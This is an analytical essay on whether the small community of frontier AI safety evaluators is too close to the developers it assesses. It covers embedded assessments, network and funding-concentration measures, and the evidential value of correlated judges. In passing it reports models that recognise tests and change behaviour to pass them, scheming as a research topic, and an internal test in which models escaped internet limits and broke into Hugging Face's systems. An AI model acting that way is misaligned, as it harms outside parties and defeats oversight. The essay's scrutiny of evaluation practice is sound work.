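# Insularity and mutual deference among the people who build and audit AI safety evaluations

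## Who evaluates frontier AI, and what insularity and deference mean

An AI safety evaluation is a test or structured assessment of what an AI system can do, what it tends to do, or what its safeguards stop it from doing. The companies that train the most capable models, known as frontier developers, include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. They run many evaluations themselves and also bring in third-party evaluators, outside organisations that examine their models or safety practices. These organisations are few and mostly small. Lawmakers and the public have started to rely on their findings, but some of their staff have close friends at the developers, and some critics think the evaluators are too close to the developers to assess them properly.

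### Evaluations, audits and the reasons for using outsiders

According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), evaluators typically give a system a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses. Some tests measure capability, for instance at hacking or biology. Others look for bad behaviour, such as lying or taking on tasks that nobody assigned. Some evaluations examine the company's safety procedures rather than the model. A developer that finds a dangerous capability may add safeguards and test again before deciding whether to release the model. Alex Mallen, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure the results hold outside the test. Evaluators also worry about models that recognise a test and change their behaviour to pass it.

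An audit is stricter than an evaluation because someone independent must assess the subject against a stated standard, and other people then rely on the result. A financial auditor, for example, compares a company's books with accounting rules, and investors who have never met the auditor buy shares partly on the strength of the opinion. An evaluation needs none of that. A developer's own staff can run one, with no pass mark, just to see what a model does. Journalists sometimes use the two words interchangeably. Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, describes evaluators as people who audit AI systems on behalf of the companies that create them. But evaluators told NPR that no standards yet govern how they work with developers or what goes into their reports, and lawmakers in a few American states have only begun to write some. So most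 of what people call AI auditing is still evaluation.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) cites validation of safety claims, protection against blind spots and greater transparency as reasons to use outside evaluators. Outsiders may also know more than the developer about a specialist subject. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds a different reason. Anthropic cannot publish everything that bears on safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so it shows the material to evaluators and has them share evidence and reasoned conclusions. An evaluator can contribute knowledge of biology well while being on excellent terms with the developer's staff. Independence matters more when evaluators examine evidence on behalf of people who will never see it, because the public then has little besides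 the evaluators' independence and competence to rely on.

Most third-party evaluators have so far tested models remotely, through a software interface. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) argue that remote testing misses risks that depend on how a developer uses and supervises its models internally. They recommend embedded assessments, in which evaluators typically work in the developer's offices and have nearly the same access to systems, staff and documents as an employee. Similar arrangements already exist in banking, nuclear power and meat production.

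### The evaluators in late 2026

The main bodies, with their size where they have made it public, are these:

- METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. It studies whether developers are on track to lose control of AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. It tests models, reviews developers' risk reports and investigates incidents. TIME counted 20 employees in March 2024. In November 2026 METR named 32 people on its website in technical and operations roles, so its full staff is at least that large.
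- Apollo Research specialises in scheming, which it defines in Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) as AI models covertly subverting their developers in pursuit of unintended goals. It also offers a monitoring product called Watcher.
- Redwood Research is a nonprofit that works on the risk of humans losing control of AI systems. Its researchers have twice joined METR's on work inside OpenAI.
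- Transluce is a nonprofit research lab that evaluates model behaviour, including deception and manipulation, and builds tools for other researchers to do so.
- SecureBio is a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology. Anthropic sorts its outside evaluators into three tiers by access and freedom to publish, and Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) places SecureBio in the lowest and METR, alone, in the highest.
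- The UK AI Security Institute is a government body, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and tests models before their release.
- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation is its American counterpart, inside the federal standards agency NIST. It began as the US AI Safety Institute.
- Irregular is a security company, formerly Pattern Labs, that tests models' hacking ability. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* links to a report that names Irregular as the source of misconfigurations behind incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic.
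- Vals AI is a company that benchmarks models on professional work such as law and finance.
- Accenture, the consulting firm, owns the British AI company Faculty and became an evaluator for Anthropic in September 2026.
- Goodfire is a company that analyses the internal workings of models and began work with OpenAI in November 2026.

The same names recur from one developer to the next. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI named the British and American institutes, METR, Apollo and Pattern Labs as outside testers, with its o3 model as the example. METR has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Money is no longer the obvious limit on its growth, since METR's *Updates* record about $71 million in funding commitments over the six months to August 2026. People are scarcer. Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive,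 has complained of trouble hiring enough researchers, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*

### From ARC Evals to embedded assessors

Barnes left OpenAI in the summer of 2022 after three years there. She told TIME that she wanted a neutral third party to develop evaluations, and that she expected to argue for safety more effectively from outside. She started alone, under the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a safety research nonprofit. Her project, named ARC Evals, examined OpenAI's GPT-4 before its release. In December 2023 it became a separate nonprofit, METR.

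By 2024 some people thought of METR as the companies' auditor. METR corrected them in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, saying that it had not audited GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude and had not meant to claim that it provided meaningful oversight. It described the work as informal pilots or research collaborations under nondisclosure agreements. METR had no right or duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found, nobody formally expected the results to affect a release, and its access was too limited for a proper evaluation. ARC had said that it would have to test the final version of GPT-4 and do its own fine-tuning (extra training that can bring out hidden abilities) to judge the model's risks reliably.

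Much of the later work was an attempt to fill those gaps. In October 2025 METR published a review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk, in which it checked the developer's reasoning as well as its model. In March 2026 one METR staff member spent three weeks working on Anthropic's agent-monitoring systems, which Charnock and colleagues count as the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer.

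The next one followed an internal test in July 2026, in which OpenAI's models got round the limits on their internet access and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR staff and one Redwood researcher investigated. OpenAI first gave them two days onsite and then invited them back twice, for six days in all, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. There was far too much material for three people, so they handed a good deal of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers."

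After earlier pilots of embedded evaluation, AI companies began making public commitments to it in September 2026. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators on an ongoing basis, and Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to give outsiders "employee-like access". Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft signalled general support. Six days later more than a hundred researchers and practitioners signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). One condition, which bears directly on insularity, is that each developer embed several organisations with differing viewpoints and let them report where their conclusions differ from one another's and from the company's. At the end of the month executives of six companies signed a voluntary White House accord that includes work with an independent auditor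 or evaluator.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and internal tools (CNA, *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*). A week later, METR disclosed that one of its employees and one of Redwood's had spent three weeks on OpenAI's internal monitoring system. On 5 November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on about eleven weeks of company data and on staff interviews. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models roughly twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic regards that project as separate from its programme for embedding evaluators, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

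OpenAI named its own assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Six Apollo staff are to work inside OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce agreed to six weeks from early December, with a fuller assessment intended for early 2027. METR is to study misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire's findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers.

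The announcement drew immediate complaints. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, objected to the programme's narrow scope and its limits on talking with employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but judged that the programme falls short of Altman's pledge. The critics are right that it falls short, because one of the assessors agrees. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. At the start of December 2026, embedded assessment at OpenAI was a set of short pilots,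 and Transluce's was due to run into January.

### Insularity, deference, capture and familiarity

Insularity is a group's habit of drawing its people, methods, funding and criticism mainly from within itself. An amateur choir is insular if it recruits its members' friends, picks its conductor from the altos and performs for relatives. It may sing beautifully, but nobody in the hall is likely to say so if the tenors are flat.

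Mutual deference means that members accept one another's judgements, or the developer's, without checking them as they would a stranger's. If three friends recommend the same garage, but two have never used it and are repeating what the third told them, you think you have three opinions when you have only one. Insularity makes deference easier, but either can exist without the other. Some very closed groups argue constantly, and plenty of people defer to a surgeon they met that morning.

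Capture occurs when an overseer comes to serve the interests, or share the outlook, of those it oversees. It may involve bribes, but it doesn't have to. For example, a parking warden who has worked the same street for ten years and knows every shopkeeper on it may come to feel that the rules exist to keep the loading bays free for deliveries.

Auditors use the term "familiarity threat" for the loss of scepticism that comes from long or close acquaintance with a client. A teacher who has given the same pupil top marks for four years reads the next essay a little faster, though she still wants to mark it correctly. This differs from a change in motive, where the evaluator looks as closely as ever but wants something else. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) draws a comparison with accountancy, where an auditor who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally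 be considered to have a conflict of interest.

Embedded assessment makes this threat harder to avoid. Charnock and colleagues are surely right to list evaluators' growing familiarity with a developer's systems among the benefits, since it speeds up the response to an incident. But evaluators who get to know the systems also get to know the people who built them. The challenges listed in their summary are intellectual property, legal and reputational exposure, and staff time, but not loss of scepticism.

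### Closeness, deference and worse findings

Critics of the evaluators tend to treat three claims as one: that the group is closely connected, that its members defer, and that its findings are worse as a result. The Blaze's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026), a partisan article, is an extreme case. It goes from a list of METR's personal and institutional ties straight to "opportunities for evaluation bias, moral dilemmas, fraud, and corruption", without identifying any METR finding that the ties distorted. Gyges is more careful, and objects separately that METR is not independent of Anthropic, that it has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has at the company. The objections about staffing and authority do not depend on personal ties between the two organizations.

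Closeness is the easiest of the claims to establish, because past employers, donors and shared offices are often on public record. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. But so few people have the skills for this work that some closeness comes with the expertise, and closeness shows only that people had an opportunity to defer to each other. Barnes spent three years at OpenAI and says she was one of its most openly critical employees. If her account is accurate, her case shows that people with ties to a company can still be willing to object.

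Showing deference requires evidence of conduct, such as whether an evaluator reran the developer's test or accepted the number, and whether a reviewer questioned a friend's report as hard as a rival's. Agreement alone is weak evidence. After METR's November report, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that many of its conclusions matched his own, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR may have absorbed the company's view, or both may have read the same data correctly. The report also disclosed disagreements within METR's team, which is slight evidence against deference among its members but isn't evidence either way about deference to Anthropic.

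Worse findings are the hardest effect of insularity to show, because they can have other causes. The Hugging Face investigation had real weaknesses, but six days onsite, no access to the model and a reliance on unreliable AI agents are enough to explain them. Three investigators with no ties to OpenAI would have had the same trouble under the same limits. Deference can also go a long time without causing errors, because an evaluator who accepts a developer's figures unchecked still publishes a good result as long as the figures are sound. Showing that closeness has harmed the findings would require either errors that someone outside the group later caught, or a second assessment of the same model, with the same access, by people who have no ties to the developer or the first team.

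## Mapping the ties between evaluators, funders and developers

An outsider can measure how close evaluators, funders and developers are by applying social network analysis to public records. You list the people and organisations, record the ties between them, and compare the pattern with the one you would expect if people chose colleagues and grantees regardless of group.

### Recording the ties

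The rule for who counts as inside the group has to be set first, because changing it later can produce almost any answer. Most of the remaining work is reading. Staff biographies give past employers, co-authored papers show who has worked with whom, and public code repositories show which evaluators run their tests on the same software. Donor lists, funders' grant databases and charities' tax filings show where money comes from, and the filings of American nonprofits also name board members. Training programmes often publish lists of alumni. One of the best known is MATS, which pairs early-career researchers with mentors. According to *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the AI policy outlet Transformer, applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years, and a tight circle of donors pays for many such programmes.

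Each kind of tie needs its own count. A bug in shared testing software can spoil the results of two evaluators who have never met. Evaluators who sit on the same board may find it awkward to criticise each other in print, even if they use entirely different methods. A single combined score would not show which of these problems is present.

A map of these ties is more useful if it also records who controls what. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) distinguish the authority to design an evaluation from control of the resources it needs, such as computing power, data, funding and model access. They used public documents to code the roles of ten government institutes in three joint testing exercises. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya's institute progressed from annotating data to designing tasks, but the documents don't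 show it running a model. A map that recorded only joint participation would make Kenya's institute look equal to Britain's.

The coding rule for money is worth copying. A philanthropic grant counts as under the evaluator's control for as long as it lasts, but a company's free credits count as only partly so, because the company can withdraw them at any time. The method's weakness is that it relies on documents, so it misses work that nobody wrote up.

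### The E–I index

The E–I index measures how far a group's ties stay within it:

E–I = (external ties − internal ties) / all ties

The index runs from −1, when every tie is internal, to +1, when every tie is external. If an evaluation team has 20 working relationships, 5 with people outside the AI safety community and 15 inside it, its index is (5 − 15) / 20, or −0.5.

That number should be compared with the index that chance would produce. If the safety community makes up 5% of the people the team could have worked with, random mixing would give about 95 external ties in every 100 and an index of (95 − 5) / 100, or +0.9, which is far above the index of the team in the example. In general, a group that makes up a share *p* of the available people has an expected index of 1 − 2*p*.

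Most of the argument will be about *p*, because the community is a tiny part of all machine learning researchers but a much larger part of the people who know how to test whether an AI agent can sabotage its developer. If it made up 40% of the suitable people, the expected index would be +0.2. At 75%, the expected index would be −0.5, and random selection from the suitable people would produce the team's apparently closed circle. A defender of the evaluators can therefore accept the count and still deny that it shows a preference for insiders.

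The defence is weak if "suitable" means "has already done this kind of work", because the group has then defined its own pool and the index can't detect recruiting from friends. A security engineer or a bank examiner might learn the job in six months. It is more honest to report the index against both a narrow pool and a wide one, and to say who belongs to each. With only 20 ties, a few doubtful cases are also worth checking, because moving two of them from internal to external raises the index by 0.2.

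### Funding concentration

The usual measure of funding concentration is the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which competition authorities use to judge whether a few firms dominate a market. The index is the sum of the squares of each donor's share of total funding. It is 1 when there is a single donor and 0.1 when ten donors give equal amounts.

Suppose an evaluator has $10 million, with $6 million from one foundation, $3 million from a pooled fund and $1 million from an individual. The index is 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1², or 0.46. Dividing 1 by 0.46 gives about 2.2, so the evaluator is roughly as dependent on its donors as if it had two equal donors and a much smaller third.

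If the pooled fund gets all its money from the same foundation, the true shares are 90% and 10%, the index is 0.82, and the evaluator has in effect 1.2 donors. Its donor page would look the same, so anyone mapping these ties has to trace pooled money back to its original donors, at least for the larger grants.

### METR's staff and donors

METR is a useful test case because it names its donors and many of its staff, and because people have publicly debated the backgrounds of those staff. On a discussion forum popular with AI safety researchers, Barnes wrote that only two or three of METR's employees had been working full-time in technical AI safety before they joined. Another user disagreed, saying they recognised about half the names on the staff list as people who had been around the field for four to eight years, and listed fourteen of them, including Barnes.

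Barnes went through the names one by one. She had not counted people whose earlier experience was a fellowship or a part-time contract, people who came straight from university, or staff in non-technical roles. She also pointed out a clear case the critic had missed and admitted that her first wording was an overstatement.

Barnes and the critic were mostly answering different questions. Barnes wanted to know whether METR was taking scarce researchers away from other safety work, which hiring a student out of a degree doesn't do. The critic's broader count is better for studying insularity, because a summer fellowship or a grantmaking job can shape a person's outlook and friendships as much as a technical post can.

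The index depends heavily on which definition of an insider is used. If each person's background counts as one tie, three insiders among the 32 technical and operations staff whom METR now names would give (29 − 3) / 32, or about +0.8. If half were insiders, the result would be 0. These figures are only illustrative, because the staff list has changed since the argument. The definition also changes the value expected by chance. If full-time technical safety researchers were 1% of the people METR could have hired, chance would give +0.98, and even Barnes's count would show some tilt towards insiders, though hardly a worrying one.

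Transformer reports that several METR researchers came from frontier developers, and that METR has hired people from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours and from Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors. Longview's pooled funds also appear among METR's donors.

METR names a fairly mixed set of donors. Its first large-scale institutional funding came through The Audacious Project, an initiative housed at TED. Other donors include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and METR has also received donations recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund. One donor, the AI Security Institute, is also an evaluator and a partner of METR's. METR takes no money from frontier AI companies and refuses donations made or directed by their employees, but it uses the free model access the companies provide.

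METR discloses much more about its donors than many charities do, but it gives names without amounts, so the concentration index can't be calculated. On its page, METR names 17 donors or groups of donors and says there are many others. The index would be about 0.06 if those 17 had given equal amounts and the rest almost nothing, and close to 1 if one of them had given nearly everything. Two of the entries are pooled funds or groups of pooled funds, which could hide a common source.

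### Funders with ties to developers

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, is the best-known large funder in the field. It has granted more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the transition to advanced AI, according to Transformer, which discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder. The total includes grants to universities and individual researchers as well as nonprofits, so it doesn't show how much went to evaluators. METR's page doesn't name Coefficient Giving as a donor.

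The people and organisations involved have disclosed some of the personal ties themselves. Open Philanthropy, a major funder of the field, acknowledged in the public summary of its conflict-of-interest policy that many of its team had close personal ties to organisations that benefited from its grants. It said that these ties could give staff useful context while creating actual, potential or perceived conflicts. Holden Karnofsky, one of its co-founders, has written that his wife is president and a co-founder of the developer Anthropic, and that he regularly opens meetings by saying so.

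To show that a path on the map led to influence over a grant, you would also need to know who made the decision and whether the person with the tie stepped aside. Funders' databases usually record each grant's recipient, amount and date, so you can at least check whether an evaluator of the developer in question received money while the tie existed.

Secondary accounts of AI safety funding can be badly wrong. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a newsletter article, attributes 30 to 40 per cent of all tracked AI safety funding to Coefficient Giving. If correct, that share alone would put the field's concentration index at 0.09 to 0.16 or higher. But the article first gives $336 million as the funder's spending on AI safety since 2017, and later as its spending on all causes since 2011. It also describes a pledge of up to $37.8 billion as roughly seven times that sum, when it is more than a hundred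 times. These errors make the 30 to 40 per cent estimate too unreliable to use without recalculating it from the grant records.

Some organisations are connected only through a shared funder. Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that many prominent evaluation organisations get their money from the same sources as supposedly independent policy groups that campaign for more evaluations. In effect, the policy groups are lobbying for their sister organisations' funding. Leicht thinks this came about for good reasons, since commercial testing firms had little interest in long-range risks, but that it gives opponents an easy line of attack. The essay gives no grant amounts, but the claim is easy to test. A map that records only direct ties between evaluators and policy groups would miss this shared funding.

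### The community around the evaluators

Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) studied how people come to have these ties, which counting them doesn't explain. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, they examined how the AI safety community develops and maintains itself through four activities: online community-building (including web forums and career advice), forecasting of AI progress, safety research, and prize competitions.

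The paper's main finding is that several overlapping groups have merged into a single "epistemic community", with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. The groups had formed around effective altruism (a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with a given amount of money or effort), concern for the long-term future, and the study of threats to human survival. Community-building and research reinforce each other. In the paper's example, one community supplies an imaginary student's reading, career plan and professional literature. The student joins a campus reading group, follows the online forums, chooses a career in reducing AI risk and takes a job building language models, then reads safety papers on the same forums in the evenings.

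Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, reads the study as describing close-knit networks that depend on trust and reputation, with a risk of intellectual monoculture. His own pilot gives some reason to worry about that trust. None of the ten alignment papers he examined cited an independent check of its central claim, such as a replication or an outside audit. However, the sample is tiny, he coded the papers alone, and he would not have counted checks published after the papers.

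Ahmed and colleagues are convincing about the mechanism, but their study gives no baseline for judging how unusual it is, because it describes one community in depth and deliberately leaves parallel ones aside. Particle physicists, for example, also share reading lists, gossip and job markets. The study also appeared in a critical setting, a special issue of the journal *First Monday* on AI and power. According to Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, the issue's editors argued that a small group of industrialists constrains what computer scientists can publish. Neither the lack of a baseline nor the critical setting makes the finding wrong.

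*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) does have a baseline. It examines the divide between AI safety, which concentrates on loss of control and catastrophe, and AI ethics, which concentrates on present harms such as bias. Roytburg and Miller used keywords and then a language model to select 6,442 papers on either subject from about 102,000 at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They scored each paper by its share of safety keywords, scored authors by their papers, and drew a network of the 4,564 authors who had at least two of the selected papers.

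In that network, 83.1% of collaborations were between people on the same side, giving an E–I index of about −0.66. Random mixing would give an index near 0, since the two sides are similar in size. Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels a thousand times while keeping the network fixed, and confirmed that chance was an unlikely explanation. For safety researchers alone, 73.5% of collaborations were with each other, an index of −0.47.

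A co-written paper counts towards both authors' scores, which pushes them towards the same label, and the shuffling doesn't correct for this. Some of the 83.1% therefore comes from the method itself. It would be better to label co-authors by the papers they wrote without each other.

A second finding, that contact between the two fields depends on a few brokers, looks weaker than the headline suggests. Roytburg and Miller report that the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest paths between the fields, but the figure was still 52.9% when the labels were shuffled. Most of the concentration arises because a few people in any research network have a great many co-authors. A better-supported result is that only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs could reach each other within five steps, against an expected 21.5%.

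In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. Those with technical backgrounds worked across disciplines less often and tended to place less value on research with human subjects. The team recruited mainly through a conference meant to bring the disciplines together, so it may well have missed the most isolated researchers.

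The two studies show that many people study harm from AI but seldom write papers with safety researchers. Neither study is specifically about evaluators. Roytburg and Miller left out preprints and industry reports, and about 71% of Bo and colleagues' respondents worked in academia.

The closest thing to a map of evaluation itself is by Burden, Tešić and colleagues (2025), in *Paradigms of AI Evaluation*. They annotated more than 125 papers by purpose, method and the kind of people involved, and sorted them into six traditions:

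- Benchmarking, which compares systems on standard tests, accounted for 57% of the papers.
- Exploratory work, which tests hunches about how a system behaves, accounted for 14%.
- Construct-oriented work, which borrows from psychology to measure underlying abilities, accounted for 12%.
- "Evals", which look for dangerous abilities or unsafe behaviour, accounted for 10%, or 13 papers.
- Test, evaluation, verification and validation, an engineering tradition that tries to give guarantees, accounted for 7.9%.
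- Studies of real-world impact, often trials with human users, accounted for 3.2%.

Most third-party evaluators of frontier models belong to the "Evals" tradition. Burden and colleagues cite as typical of it a 2022 red-teaming study by researchers at Anthropic, in which people tried to provoke a model into harmful answers. Their other typical example is a 2023 study of whether models could replicate themselves, whose first author, Megan Kinniment, is on METR's technical staff. So a developer and an evaluator both helped to found this tradition, a tie that would not appear in donor lists or employment records.

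Burden and colleagues say that the traditions often developed in isolation and overlook one another's work, but they didn't measure this. They grouped papers by similarity of method, and two groups with different methods may still read each other closely. They also chose papers for variety, so the percentages don't measure each tradition's share of the field. The survey is useful as a list of places to look for outsiders. If everyone who checks an evaluator's work comes from the same tenth of the list, they may all miss problems that a psychologist who designs tests would quickly notice.

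### Expertise, bias and missing ties

A tie can carry expertise as well as bias, and the map does not distinguish between them. An evaluator who spent four years on a developer's safety team knows which internal records exist, including those the company forgot to mention. She may also share her former colleagues' view of which risks can be dismissed. Someone with no connection to the company might bring a fresher opinion but base it on much less evidence.

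Ties also save time on vetting. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had been choosing applicants for a new team, told Transformer that it was much easier when he already knew the person, because he had to vet strangers. That shortcut is sensible in hiring, but an evaluator reading a friend's safety report could take it too, even though vetting the report is the evaluator's job.

One partial remedy is to note beside each tie what it supplies and whether the evaluator could get the same thing elsewhere. If only three people understand a developer's monitoring system and all of them used to work there, an evaluator can't get that knowledge without ties to the developer. A donor's former assistant running the evaluator's events is also a tie, but it's hard to see what expertise it supplies.

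Some ties are not made public. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes a policy that sorts information into six levels, from public to siloed within the organisation, and covers subjects including METR's funding and its relationships with AI companies. METR has good reason for this, since developers would be unlikely to share unreleased models with people who talked about them. But papers and staff lists are easy to find, while some of what passes between an evaluator and a developer is confidential, so the gaps in a map drawn from public records are unlikely to be random. Such a map will probably understate the ties that matter most to its reader.

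## When agreement among evaluators counts as evidence

Agreement among evaluators is good evidence to the extent that they would have disagreed if the conclusion had been false. Suppose four evaluators all report that a new model can't evade its monitoring system. If each ran different tests, another would probably have found a weakness that one missed. If three of them relied on the fourth's report, a single mistake in that report could explain all four verdicts.

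### Followers who repeat a leader

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a layperson can choose between two experts who disagree. One method is to count how many other experts take each side. Goldman objects with the case of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. The followers are exactly as reliable as the guru because their opinions always match his, but even a hundred of them add no evidence beyond his own opinion. His other example is a rumour that people pass on without checking.

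Goldman backs this up with probability theory. A listener should ask how much more likely an expert's opinion would be if the claim were true than if it were false, a number known as the likelihood ratio. Suppose an evaluator called Xenia judges a safeguard sound 80% of the time when it is sound and 20% of the time when it isn't. Her ratio is 4, so a listener who began at even odds should now be 80% confident. Then her colleague Yusuf agrees with her. The combined ratio is

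[P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H)]

Here H is the claim that the safeguard is sound, and X and Y stand for Xenia and Yusuf believing it. The right-hand bracket is Yusuf's contribution. If he always copies Xenia, the bracket equals 1 and the listener should stay at 80%. It also equals 1 if he follows her only 40% of the time, as long as he is equally likely to follow her whether she is right or wrong. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector".

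If Yusuf runs his own tests, as accurate as Xenia's and with unrelated errors, the bracket is 4 and the listener's confidence should rise to 94%. If he only reads her report, but carefully enough to endorse 90% of her correct verdicts and only 45% of her mistaken ones, the bracket is 2 and the confidence should rise to 89%. Yusuf's agreement can therefore count as evidence even when he relies on Xenia's work. Goldman allows for an expert who hears another's reasons, thinks of objections the other had not considered, and agrees only after answering them.

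John Pollock, another philosopher, suggested to Goldman that we should presume experts' opinions are independent until there is evidence that they aren't. Goldman rejected this because people in the same field are so often influenced by the same third parties. The AI safety community, with its shared forums, training programmes and donors, is a good example. Goldman also treats credentials as a form of agreement, since the people who award them pass candidates who have mastered the methods and beliefs that the awarders consider fundamental. A respected fellowship on an evaluator's CV therefore adds less evidence than it seems to if the fellowship's mentors are the people she now agrees with.

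David Coady replied to Goldman in *When experts disagree* (2006). He accepts that siding with the larger number of experts is often a bad idea, but denies the general principle that a dependent opinion adds no weight. He thinks Goldman's formal argument relies on an illegitimate assumption and that the guru and rumour examples are unconvincing.

The principle can fail because people choose whom to follow. If a hundred experienced security engineers each decide to trust one researcher about containing AI agents because of her past work, their trust is evidence of how good she is, even if none of them has checked her latest result. A listener who already knew how good she was would learn nothing from their trust, but a layperson usually doesn't know. The evidence is weaker if the engineers trust her mainly because their friends do, since they have then copied the choice of whom to trust as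 well as her conclusions.

In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett proposes a test: if you could have predicted with certainty that two thinkers would agree, their shared belief is no stronger evidence than one of their beliefs alone. Before opening a second evaluator's report, a reader can write down what she expects it to conclude and how sure she is. If she was almost certain and the report concludes what she expected, it shouldn't change her view much.

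### Counting correlated judges

Most evaluators are only partly independent of each other. A standard statistical method converts a number of partly dependent evaluators into an equivalent number of independent ones.

Suppose *n* judges estimate the same quantity. Their errors average out to zero over many questions and have the same variance, σ², and the errors of any two judges have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the sum of their errors is made up of *n* variances of σ² each and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances of ρσ² each. Dividing the total by *n*² gives the variance of the judges' average:

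σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

The average of *m* independent judges has a variance of σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal and solving for *m* gives the effective number of judges:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Ten judges count as ten independent judges when the correlation between them, ρ, is 0, as about 5.3 when it is 0.1, and as only 1.8 when it is 0.5. Recruiting more of the same kind hardly helps. When ρ is 0.5, a hundred judges count as 1.98, and no number can count as more than two.

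This happens because averaging cancels the errors particular to each judge but not the errors they all share. If five cooks weigh a bag of flour on the same faulty scales, their readings will agree but all be wrong, and using a second set of scales would help more than having a sixth cook repeat the weighing on the first.

The correlation ρ in the formula is between evaluators' errors, not their answers. Two excellent evaluators agree nearly all the time because both are usually right, so frequent agreement is weak evidence about ρ. To estimate ρ, you need questions whose answers later became known, so that you can check whether the evaluators got the same ones wrong. Few such questions exist for frontier AI, so any value of ρ for its evaluators is a guess, and it is better to try several values. The four organisations that OpenAI named as assessors in November 2026 would count as about 3.1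 independent judges at a correlation of 0.1 and 1.6 at 0.5. Both figures assume that the four are answering the same question, which is mostly not the case.

The formula also leaves out any constant bias. If every judge underestimates a danger by the same amount on every question, averaging their estimates doesn't reduce that error. Goldman thought that a bias shared by a whole research community was harder for a layperson to spot than one expert's financial interest, because every additional expert the layperson consults has it too.

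### Informational cascades

Judges can start with independent evidence and still waste most of it because of the order in which they speak. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, showed that this can happen even when people reason perfectly and don't care about fitting in. In their model, people take turns choosing between two options. Each has a private clue and can see all the earlier choices, but not the clues behind them. An informational cascade begins when it makes sense for someone to follow the earlier choices whatever her own clue suggests.

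Suppose a series of evaluators must say whether a safeguard works. The safeguard has a 50% chance of working, and each evaluator's private test gives the right answer 70% of the time. An evaluator whose evidence is evenly balanced tosses a coin.

1. Ana goes first. She has only her own test, so she reports its result.
2. Ben can work out Ana's result from her verdict. If his test agrees with hers, he gives the same verdict. If it disagrees, the two results cancel out and he tosses a coin.
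3. Chloe uses her own test if Ana and Ben disagree, because their verdicts cancel out. If they agree, she sides with them even when her own test points the other way.
4. Dev knows that Chloe would have sided with Ana and Ben whatever her test showed, so her verdict tells him nothing. He is in the position she was in, and he follows too. So does everyone after him.

Chloe does well to ignore her own test, although her decision looks odd. Suppose Ana and Ben both report that the safeguard works and Chloe's test suggests that it doesn't. Her result cancels Ana's, which leaves Ben's verdict. With his coin toss taken into account, Ben would agree with Ana 85% of the time if she were right and 65% if she were wrong. The odds that the safeguard works are therefore 85 to 65, or about 57%.

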